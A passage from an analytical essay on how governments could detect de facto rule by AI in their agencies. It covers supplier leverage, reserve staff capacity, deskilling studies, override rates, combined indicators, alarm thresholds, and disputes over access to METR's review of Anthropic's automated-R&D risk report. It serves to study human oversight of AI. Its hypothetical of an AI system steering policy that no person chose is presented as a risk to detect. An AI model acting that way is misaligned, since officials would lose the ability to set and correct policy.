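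The supplier's leverage was limited in this case. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the Pentagon changed suppliers instead of changing its policy. Its dependence slowed its departure but didn't prevent it. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's formal blacklisting. According to Scientific American, OpenAI initially accepted the Pentagon's demand, then added restrictions on surveillance after a backlash. The result might have been different if every capable supplier had insisted on the same terms, because ten suppliers that all refuse a use offer no more choice about it than one does, whatever the Herfindahl index is. The leverage also belonged to a company rather than to its AI, so this case doesn't show rule by an AI.

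A government can depend heavily on a model that nobody can withdraw. The FSB notes that firms can store open-weight models, whose internal parameters are public, on their own premises. An agency that runs a model this way might lose as much from a failure as one that uses a developer-hosted model, but the developer couldn't switch it off remotely. Two agencies with the same $L$ can therefore differ greatly in how exposed they are to a developer's decisions, so a government register should record who can withdraw or restrict each system.

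The difficulty of withdrawing an AI system can also shape decisions without any threat. Suppose a minister wants to exempt small firms from a licensing rule, but the agency's AI can't apply the exemption reliably and a replacement would take six months. If the minister drops the idea, the system has affected policy. Old computer systems have long had the same effect, so one such case isn't evidence of AI rule. It would be more worrying if ministers kept dropping policies for this reason, or if the supplier chose which policies the system would support.

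An agency could log every proposal that officials changed or abandoned because an AI system couldn't carry it out or a supplier wouldn't allow it. The log would show where dependence affected actual decisions, which measures of concentration or replacement time can't show alone. It would miss some cases, because officials who know what the system can't handle may stop proposing it.

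## Whether officials could still do the work without AI

Officials can take work back from an AI system only if somebody can still do it. Reserve capacity is the share of an office's normal work that its staff could do to an acceptable standard without AI. It depends on having enough staff with the right skills, and records and tools they can use without AI.

The scarcest resource limits how much work an office could do without AI. Suppose a licensing office handles 10,000 cases a week with AI. It has 100 staff who could each decide 40 cases a week by hand, or 4,000 altogether. If only 75 of them can still do this to an acceptable standard, the total drops to 3,000. If staff also have to find files through an old search screen that can handle only 2,500 requests a week, the office can decide only 2,500 cases, so its reserve capacity is 25% of its normal caseload. Retraining the other 25 staff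 wouldn't raise that figure until somebody fixed the search screen.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations benchmark their ability to restore human decision-making, in case people start losing control faster. They worry that, past some threshold, people may no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing needed to take decisions back. Organisations would have to maintain expertise, institutional knowledge and "deliberative infrastructure", which presumably means the committees and procedures people use to reach decisions together. Reserve capacity is a poor measure of this infrastructure, because an office might have plenty of skilled clerks even if the legislature above it hasn't debated licensing policy for ten years.

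### Surviving an outage and taking the work back

If the office's AI fails, 10,000 new cases still arrive each week and staff decide 2,500 of them. After four weeks, 30,000 cases are waiting. Suppose the office can handle 12,000 cases a week once the AI returns. That leaves 2,000 a week for the backlog, so clearing it takes 15 weeks. In general, the backlog from an outage of $T$ weeks takes $T(a-h)/s$ weeks to clear, where $a$ is the number of cases arriving each week, $h$ is the number staff can decide each week by hand and $s$ is the office's weekly spare capacity once the AI returns.

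| Cases a week by hand | Spare capacity a week once AI returns | Backlog after four weeks | Weeks to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,000 | 30,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 4,000 | 30,000 | 7.5 |

Doubling the spare capacity shortens the recovery more than doubling the reserve capacity does. But the office could get that spare capacity by buying more computing power, so a fast recovery doesn't show that people can do the work. A quick switch to another supplier's AI doesn't show this either.

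A reserve capacity of 25% might be enough for an outage. If 2,000 of the weekly cases are urgent, staff could decide those and let the others wait. But it would not be enough if a new government wanted people to decide every case from then on. That would take 250 skilled staff at 40 cases a week each, and the office has 75. If it could train 50 a year and nobody left, reaching 250 would take three and a half years, during which some of the 75 would be busy teaching. An auditor should therefore report both how much urgent work the office could cover tomorrow and how long a full return to human work would take.

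### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

The most discussed evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics used it on some days and not on others, so *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could examine how doctors performed without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for 27.6 years on average.

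In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

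It is less clear that the doctors had lost skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, rather than just change their habits. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

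The doctors in the study also found adenomas less often on days with AI (25.3% of examinations) than before AI was introduced (28.4%), which is another reason for caution. Lost skill could explain this if the AI only partly made up for it, but so could tired doctors or a different mix of patients.

A Norwegian trial with a different design found no clear loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted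 for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their results resemble what an office might see on the first day of an outage. The Norwegian doctors had gone back to working without it, which gave them time to recover old habits. The Norwegian trial also excluded the smallest polyps, and its results for the experienced doctors are statistically consistent with a drop of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

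*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classifies the evidence for lost skill as a "signal", meaning a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. That classification seems about right for medicine.

Research on airline pilots is older and shows more clearly which skills fade. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) and found their hand-flying mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental work that the automation usually did, such as tracking the plane's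 position and noticing instrument failures.

### Accountants and new recruits

The closest match to a licensing office is a group of accountants whose managers withdrew the software that automated accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). The accountants had used the software for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026).

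*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how an entire organisation can lose the ability to carry out an accounting process without its software. As people rely on automation, they grow complacent. They pay less attention to what the software is doing, stop maintaining their own knowledge and check the results less carefully, which makes them rely on it more. Staff and managers may not notice, because the software keeps producing the accounts.

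This is a case study of older software, so it can't show how common the problem is. But the accountants did rule-based office work and remained accountable for it, much like officials. Unlike the bowels the doctors examined, licensing law can change within a few years, so an official who stopped deciding cases three years ago could remember everything perfectly and still get today's cases wrong.

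Other studies concern people who never learned the work. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers completed a task using a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz a few minutes later, compared with 67% for those without one, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

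Scores seemed to depend on how the engineers used the assistant. Those who had it write or fix their code averaged under 40%, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. The groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better scorers may just have been more curious. Still, the trial is relevant to a new official who learns licensing by approving AI drafts. It does not show whether an official with twenty years' experience would forget how to write a draft.

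Anthropic also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and interviewed 53 of them, about how AI was changing their work (Anthropic 2025, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*). Some worried about a "paradox of supervision", in which using AI may erode the coding skills they need to supervise it. A few deliberately solve problems without AI to keep their skills. Others weren't worried, including one who said their skills were certainly fading but would come back if needed, though nobody tested this. The accountants are a reason to doubt it, because their case shows that people can be poor judges of skills they haven't used for years.

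Performance without AI can also drop before people have had time to lose their skills. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading comprehension questions, about half of them with AI at first. After the researchers removed the AI, that group solved 76% of the remaining questions, compared with 89% for the group that never had it, and also skipped more of them. People are unlikely to have become worse at reading during the experiment, so the likelier explanation is that they gave up sooner. Officials could show the same drop if their office switched off its AI for a day.

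### Testing reserve capacity

Good work done with AI reveals little about what staff could do without it. Yao (2026) argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two competitive programmers can produce equally good work with AI while having learned very different amounts. Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site and compared their practice records with results in contests that prohibit AI. Among newer users who reached those contests, the ones whose practice had shifted most towards patterns typical of AI use tended to do better in them. So an auditor can't treat heavy AI use as proof of lost skill either, and has to test staff without AI.

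The simplest test is a scheduled day without AI. The licensing office normally handles 2,000 cases a day and could decide about 500 by hand, so a day without AI would leave it 1,500 behind. With spare capacity of 400 cases a day, it would catch up in just under four working days, so it could run the test every month.

Reserve capacity should count only acceptable decisions, because staff can work fast and badly. Suppose they finish 625 cases, and a panel that doesn't know who decided them finds 80% acceptable. That leaves 500 acceptable cases, for a reserve capacity of 25%. Counting all 625 would have given 31%.

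Someone has to choose the passing standard before the test. If AI gets 98% of cases right and officials got 92% right before it was introduced, officials would have failed a 98% standard even then. Their earlier accuracy is a fairer standard for judging whether they have lost any ability. The office could estimate it by having the panel score archived files. The earlier standard may still be too low if the public now expects better.

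A one-day test without AI can overstate or understate what staff can do. They can put off difficult files until the next day or secretly use a chatbot on their phones. They may also do worse than they would after a week, because they have to look up where everything is. Running the test for several days in a row would help show whether staff have lost the skill or are just out of practice. If output doubles between Monday and Thursday, the main problem was lack of practice.

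An agency could check the quality of unaided work without stopping the whole office by giving staff a random sample of cases to decide without AI each month. It should choose the staff at random too, because volunteers will probably be the people who have kept in practice. The sample can reveal a loss of skill that seeded cases miss, because an approver might notice an expired certificate in a finished draft but be unable to write the order from scratch.

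In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. They think it isn't harmful in itself for doctors to practise one task less and spend the time on another, but it becomes unsafe when the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need if the AI is missing or wrong.

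Unaided days and sampled cases test the records and tools properly only if the rest of the computer system is also disrupted. Hospitals prepare for computer downtime by practising with paper forms and backup copies of patient records, then entering everything into the system afterwards. A licensing office could run a similar drill, in which staff would have to find the files, look up the current rules, work out who may sign, and issue a valid order. They might discover that the only up-to-date version of the rules is a set of instructions written for the AI.

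Another kind of drill would test whether officials can make a new policy without AI. The agency would give a group of officials a new aim, such as making licences easier for small firms to get, and ask them to write a rule and apply it to 100 old files without AI. An office could pass every outage drill and fail this one if its staff can apply the existing policy but no longer know how to make a new one. Failing this drill may be a more important sign of AI rule than failing an outage drill.

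### Staffing as an early warning

Staffing figures are cruder than tests, but an agency already has them and can use them to foresee a decline years before an outage drill would show it. Suppose 80 of the licensing office's 100 staff did the job before AI, and a tenth of those remaining leave each year. About 47 will be left after five years and 28 after ten.

Chan and colleagues propose tracking headcount and how researchers divide their time as AI takes over more AI research. They define oversight capacity as the ability to understand the work plus the resources, including staff, to control it. An auditor can use headcount to judge only the resources, and even that judgment can be wrong. For example, the licensing office could keep all 100 staff but move 60 of them to answering the phones. A record of the hours staff spend deciding cases would show the change.

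Entry-level hiring matters because junior staff become the experienced staff later on. Software development is an early example. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the number of employed American developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while the number of older developers at the same firms has grown by 6% to 12%. The comparison within firms makes a general slump a less likely explanation, but doesn't prove that AI caused the difference. The pattern suggests that total headcount could look healthy for years after a profession stopped training replacements.

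New recruits may also learn less from colleagues. Some of Anthropic's senior engineers said that junior staff asked them fewer questions because they went to the AI instead, although one thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. An office that wants to keep its knowledge could count how many recruits decide cases by hand during training, and how many pass a test without AI before they get access to it.

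### Which skills are worth keeping

Keeping skills that nobody uses is expensive. To have full reserve capacity, the licensing office would need 250 skilled staff, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. Societies rightly let many skills lapse, such as copying documents by hand, even though printers can fail. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, who worry about lost skills, accept that people must give up obsolete ones to benefit from technology. One of Anthropic's engineers questioned the whole idea of getting rusty at coding, because it assumes that coding will one day go back to how it was.

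The cost also gives offices a reason to let their reserve shrink as AI improves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. Having workers do more of the work lowers output now but builds skill the firm can use when the AI fails. If workers can't change jobs, this fallback is the only reason to have them practice, and that reason weakens as the AI becomes more reliable. If the chance of failure in a given period drops from 5% to 0.5%, the expected benefit of the same fallback drops by 90%.

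When workers can change jobs, a firm that can't compete on pay may offer practice to attract them, because people value jobs that build their skills. This could apply to a civil service with fixed pay scales. But workers can take these skills elsewhere, so an office may end up training people for other employers, and in some cases the model predicts less practice than if workers had to stay.

A government has another reason to keep a reserve, which a firm's calculation leaves out. A new minister may want people to take over some decisions even if the AI has never failed. That option doesn't lose value as the system gets more reliable, and it may gain value, because a reliable system will probably be handling more of the work.

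Officials don't need to keep every skill. The strongest case is for keeping the ability to set aims and judge results. A licensing office could let its staff forget how to format an order or translate a certificate, as long as they can still decide what "competent" should mean and recognise when the AI's decisions don't fit that meaning. This would be much cheaper than keeping 250 people practised at the work.

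Judging work often depends on having done some of it. Anthropic's engineers described this paradox, and the quiz results also suggest this, since the people who had used AI were weakest at finding errors. But officials may not need to do much of the work to remain able to judge it. If the licensing office has 40 kinds of case and its staff decide five of each kind by hand every week, that is 200 cases, or 2% of the total, and someone would stay in practice on every kind. Nobody has shown that five of each kind a week would be enough, but unaided tests could reveal it if it weren't.

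Singh and colleagues list some easy ways to build this practice into normal work, such as requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI, or to commit to their own judgment before they consult it. The oil company Shell makes early-career staff frame a problem themselves before they use AI. In a government office, framing the problem is close to setting the aim, so it would be sensible for officials to keep doing it even where AI does the rest of the work.

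## Combining the indicators into a judgment

An office where AI writes every draft, officials rarely object and nobody could cope without the software would score badly on every indicator described so far. But people might still be firmly in control of it if the software only does faster what they would have done anyway. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises this objection to many proposed measures of lost human influence. These measures track how much people use AI, but don't distinguish uses that give people power from uses that take it away. If everyone has AI write all their code, for example, they haven't necessarily lost power in any important sense.

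The objection also applies to public trackers. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society to track gradual disempowerment. A rise in AI use would help show disempowerment only alongside evidence that people's own influence had declined.

The post suggests extra evidence, including interviews with people who use the AI, their reports of feeling disempowered, and planted errors that reveal rubber-stamping. One reply warns that planted errors can miss institutional problems, such as an official who notices a mistake but won't act for fear of liability.

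Another suggestion is to test whether people can predict what a system will do. For example, the director of a licensing agency could guess the AI's decision on 100 applications before seeing the drafts. If the AI grants 90% of applications, a director who always guesses "grant" will be right 90% of the time, so the test should use equal numbers of grants and refusals. A director who then scored 55% would barely understand the policy issued in their name. A high score would be less informative, because the director might be able to predict the decisions without being able to change them.

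### Separating disempowering conversations from ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tries to make this distinction in real conversations with AI. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. Losing a skill or deferring to an expert doesn't count in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no more disempowered on this definition, unless the lost skill was necessary for seeing the world accurately or acting on their values.

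A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. These rated how far a conversation could distort the person's beliefs, how far the person handed moral judgments to the AI, and how far they handed over decisions or actions that depend on personal values.

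Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who sent a message the AI had written and then said "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice don't usually tell the chatbot.

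The differences between subjects support the forum post's objection. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, but under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which were much less common. The amount of AI use would therefore have been a poor guide to lost power.

Over 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. A rater who called everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect a person coming to rely on Claude over months.

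Sharma and colleagues found a rising trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't say why. The AI may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users also gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A government that judged its AI by the satisfaction of the officials who use it could therefore miss the problem, or even reward it.

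For detecting AI rule, the study's bigger limitation is its definition of disempowerment. Every official in a ministry could have accurate beliefs and sound values and still have no effect on what the ministry does. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind they measured. Low rates in their study are therefore good news about conversations with AI, but little evidence about who governs.

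### Three cases with known answers

One way to test the indicators is to apply them to cases where the answer is already clear. None of the three cases here involves modern AI, but in each, someone or something other than the people in office produces the decisions.

Payroll software calculates every payslip at a large employer. Hardly anyone corrects it, and the staff couldn't pay 20,000 people by hand. But people set the salaries and tax rates, and when they change a rate, the next payslips change too.

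In the Frankish kingdom of the late seventh and early eighth centuries, the Merovingian kings held the throne while officials called mayors of the palace governed. Einhard, Charlemagne's biographer, described a king who sat on the throne with his long hair and beard and gave ambassadors answers that others had suggested or imposed. Einhard had a motive to exaggerate, since Charlemagne's father, Pepin the Short, was the mayor who deposed the last Merovingian king in 751. But the mayors also kept governing from 737 to 743, when there was no king.

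Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, used simple software to demand money back from people who had received welfare. The software spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half would appear to earn $1,000 every fortnight, even when they had truthfully reported no income. The method was unlawful and harmed many people. But ministers had approved the scheme to save money, and the government abandoned the method in 2019 and then refunded the debts.

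| Indicator | Payroll software | Mayors of the palace | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | Nearly all payslips | Most decisions of state | Most of the scheme's debt calculations |
| Hold over options | None over pay policy | Supplied the king's answers | None; people proposed the scheme |
| Overrides | Rare | Apparently none | Few, because staff no longer checked most cases |
| Dependence | High | High | Low; welfare payments continued without it |
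| Ability to work without it | Low | Low | Fairly high |
| Could those in office change the aims? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who ruled? | The employer | The mayor | The government |

The share of decisions, overrides, dependence and reserve capacity all give a false alarm for payroll. Weighting each decision by how much it could still change the outcome would fix the first of these. A payslip would then have almost no weight, because the salary and tax rules have already determined it. All five indicators give the right answer for the mayors. For Robodebt, a count of automated decisions gives a false alarm, while dependence and the hold over options give the right answer. Robodebt also shows why harm is a poor indicator of AI rule, since people can use a machine to be cruel on purpose.

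The hold over options and the ability to change the aims both separate the mayors from the other two cases without any adjustment. An auditor could measure the ability to change the aims by how long a change takes to come into effect. Suppose a legislature raises the experience required for a licence from three years to four. The auditor would count the days until at least 95% of orders follow the new rule, then compare that with similar changes made before the agency had AI. The count should start when people with the authority to change the policy decide to change it. Robodebt continued for years after people began complaining about it, mostly because the government didn't want to stop it.

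A different test is to withdraw the human instead of the machine and see whether the agency's orders change. A two-month leave with nobody filling in for the director reveals little, because a well-run office should manage that long without one. It would be more worrying if the agency went two years without a director, through an election and a change in the law, and nobody outside could tell from its decisions.

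The ability to change the aims is also not enough if the new aims come from the AI. The Merovingian king answered the ambassadors himself, but others had told him what to say. An auditor should therefore record where a policy change started, as well as whether it took effect.

### Rule by AI or by its owner

The indicators would have shown correctly that the king didn't rule, but that wouldn't have meant a machine did, because the mayor of the palace was a person. Likewise, if the licensing agency can't change what its AI system does, the company that supplies the system may still be able to.

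| | The supplier can change the orders | The supplier can't change the orders |
|---|---|---|
| **The agency can change the orders** | The agency governs for now, but the supplier could interfere | The agency governs |
| **The agency can't change the orders** | The supplier governs, if it uses the power | The AI governs |

An auditor could look for the supplier's influence by rerunning old files after each update. Suppose an update changes the outcome of 60 files out of 1,000, though no official has asked for a different policy. If the supplier intended those changes, it is making licensing policy, but if nobody did, the situation is closer to AI rule because no person chose the agency's new policy. The supplier's internal records might be the only way to tell whether the changes were intended.

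The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would track how power shifts among human institutions, namely technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. For each pair of groups, it would record the resources one has, how it can use them to influence the other, which of the other's actions it can affect and by how much, and what each would have to give up to exert or resist that influence. So far the index is a framework without data. Experts from each group are meant to choose the indicators through repeated anonymous surveys.

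That index could show that a ministry is becoming subordinate to its supplier, but it isn't designed to detect rule by AI itself, because all its actors are groups of people. Its definition of power also requires that one actor's wants or intentions affect what another does. A drafting system might determine who gets a licence without wanting anything, so the index would have to change its definition of power as well as add AI systems to its list of actors.

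The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A government that has lost power to a supplier can use competition law, a new contract or public ownership. None of these would help much if the supplier couldn't redirect the system either.

### Averages, products and maximums

Suppose an auditor scores agencies from 0 to 1 on four indicators, where 1 is the strongest sign of AI rule. The indicators are AI's share of decisions, its control over the options, the failure of human review, and the agency's inability to work without AI. One agency scores 0.5 on all four, and another scores 1, 1, 0 and 0. Both average 0.5.

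The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, treats the agencies very differently:

$$(0.5\times0.5\times0.5\times0.5)^{1/4}=0.5, \qquad (1\times1\times0\times0)^{1/4}=0.$$

In the agency that scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, AI drafts and decides everything, but officials catch its mistakes and could take the work back tomorrow. The geometric mean of zero seems about right for that agency, and the average is too alarming. But suppose a third agency scores 0, 1, 1 and 1. People there make every final choice, but they choose from a list that AI wrote, and they don't examine the list and couldn't write their own. This could well be AI rule, yet the geometric mean is also zero.

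The right rule for combining indicators depends on how they relate to each other. An average fits several imperfect measurements of the same thing, such as three tests of whether officials review drafts properly, because some of their errors cancel out. A product or geometric mean fits conditions that are all necessary, because a zero on any one makes the result zero. The maximum fits alternative routes to the same result, such as AI governing by making the decisions or by controlling the options, because either is enough.

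A formula for AI rule could combine these ideas:

$$R=\max(d,g)\times(1-c)$$

Here $d$ is the weighted share of decisions that AI makes without real review, $g$ is its control over the options, and $c$ is the ability of the people in office to change the aims. Payroll scores 0 because $c$ is 1. The mayors score 1 because $c$ is 0. Robodebt scores no more than 0.1 if $c$ is 0.9. The formula gets all three cases right, but this is weak support, since it is easy to design a formula that fits three known cases.

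The formula leaves out dependence and reserve capacity because they affect how hard AI rule would be to reverse. An agency that scores 0.2 but couldn't work without its AI may need attention sooner than one that scores 0.4 but could switch its AI off next week. Averaging dependence and reserve capacity with the rest would also count the same problem twice, because an outage causes a larger loss when staff can't do the work by hand.

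An indicator's score also depends on the scale chosen for it. If an agency would need 180 days to replace its system, its dependence score is 0.49 on a scale where a year counts as 1, but 1 on a scale where six months does. Geometric means are also very sensitive to scores close to zero. With three scores of 1 and a fourth of 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.32. Raising the fourth score to 0.05, a change that could easily be measurement error, raises the mean to 0.47. Publishing all the separate scores is safer, because readers can then see how much the verdict depends on the rule for combining them.

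### The precedent of central banks

Economists have tried to measure the gap between formal and real authority in central banks. In many countries, the central bank is legally free to set interest rates without taking orders from the government, but some governments give the orders anyway. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries over four decades. They also developed measures of actual independence, including how often the bank's governor changed and a questionnaire that specialists answered for 23 countries.

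Suppose a central bank governor's legal term is five years, but the country has changed governors five times in ten years. Its governors have lasted two years on average, and whoever removes them probably has more say over interest rates than the law suggests. In industrial countries, greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation, as economists expected. In developing countries, legal independence predicted inflation poorly, and the turnover of governors predicted it much better.

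Low turnover among central bank governors is harder to interpret than high turnover. A governor who always does what the finance minister wants will keep the job for years, so low turnover can make a politically controlled bank look independent. Rare overrides of an AI are ambiguous for the same reason, since the AI may already be doing what its overseers want.

Still, turnover is public, easy to count and hard to fake, and governments record it for other reasons. An indicator of AI rule should have the same qualities. The closest equivalent might be a record of what happens when officials and an AI system come into conflict. People are probably in charge if the agency usually changes the system, but they may not be if it usually transfers the official or drops the policy. As with governors, a low number of conflicts would prove little.

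An auditor could also adapt the specialists' questionnaire for lawyers who apply for licences on behalf of clients. These lawyers have money at stake, so they have good reason to learn who decides. If they stop writing for the director and start choosing phrases that the drafting system favours, they have judged that the system holds the real authority.

Economists could compare their measures of central bank independence with inflation, which independence was supposed to reduce. De facto AI rule has no such expected result. It might come with better or worse services, so nobody can pick the best indicator by seeing which one predicts the outcome.

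### Trends, thresholds and late alarms

RAND's interview with Boudreaux emphasizes trends, which makes sense for an uncertain measure. But somebody still has to choose a threshold for acting, because a trend alone doesn't determine when to act.

An alarm that only compares each year with the one before can miss a gradual change. Suppose it goes off when AI's share of decisions rises by more than five percentage points in a year. If the share rises by four points every year, it will go from 10% to 90% in twenty years without setting off the alarm. Also comparing each year with a fixed starting point solves this.

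Uncertainty about the level makes thresholds hard to apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Whether the estimate crossed a threshold of 2 would therefore depend on the method of analysis.

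Small differences in wording also matter near a threshold. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report stated this less firmly, with a central estimate just under 2 and a comment that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

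METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Crossing it would not in itself be a disaster, since an early warning is meant to come while the danger is still low. But it is worrying that the crossing might have become apparent to outsiders only months later.

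How early an alarm should go off depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm, $L$ the cost of a late one, and $p$ the probability that AI rule is really emerging. Acting is worthwhile when $pL>(1-p)F$, or

$$p>\frac{F}{F+L}.$$

If a late alarm does nine times as much harm as a false one, a government should act once the probability that de facto AI rule is emerging exceeds 10%. If lost authority is very hard to win back, a late alarm does even more harm, and the threshold should be lower.

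But false alarms would be common. If each of five independent indicators has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm in any year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 23%. An agency that shut down a useful system after every alarm would soon learn to ignore the indicators. Matching the response to the strength of the evidence makes more sense. One alarm could lead to a week of testing with seeded cases, which requires few resources. Several alarms together, or a failed attempt to change the policy, could justify pausing any further delegation. Withdrawing the system would require much stronger evidence.

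### Who supplies the figures

Many of the figures could come only from organisations with a stake in the result. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, in part because METR thought a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of AI models provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the wording and lack of detail of its questions, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. A ministry that asked its officials how much they relied on AI would face the same difficulties.

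Outside evaluators help only as far as the company lets them see and publish the evidence. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR saw extensive private data and interviewed about 15 employees, though Lorica notes that it didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying its release could help other AI developers move faster. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers who can't see it can't judge whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

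A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial secrecy is a reason to withhold the evidence from the public but not from a parliamentary committee.

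Anthropic's argument has some merit, because faster progress at rival companies could be dangerous. But if a legislature can't see the evidence even in confidence, it has to trust the company or the evaluator, and that is a weak basis for deciding whether people are losing control. A government that buys AI could avoid some of this problem by requiring access for auditors in its contracts before it depends on the supplier.

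Data on how people use AI raise a similar problem. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude conversations and agreed that they could publish inconvenient results, though it could still review their work for user privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. It altered or removed fewer than 5% of the categories in each study, because they described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones. This is much more access than outsiders had before. But the company called the pilot slow and resource-intensive and hasn't decided whether it can expand it, so the data may not be available every year, as a yearly indicator requires.

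AI often rates the evidence behind these indicators. Claude models graded the conversations in *Who's in Charge?* and the tasks in Anthropic's index of AI-led research. This is probably the only practical way to read a million conversations, but it carries the same risk of shared blind spots as having AI review AI's work. The risk would be lower if a different company's model also graded a sample and people checked the cases where the two models disagreed.

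### When an indicator becomes a target

Indicators can also lose their meaning once people have a reason to improve them. Suppose a ministry worries about rubber-stamping and orders every director to overturn at least 5% of drafts. A director who receives 10,000 drafts must now overturn 500. If only 200 are wrong, at least 300 of the overturned drafts will have been right. The override rate looks healthier even though applicants get worse decisions, and the ministry can no longer use it to tell whether directors are rubber-stamping.

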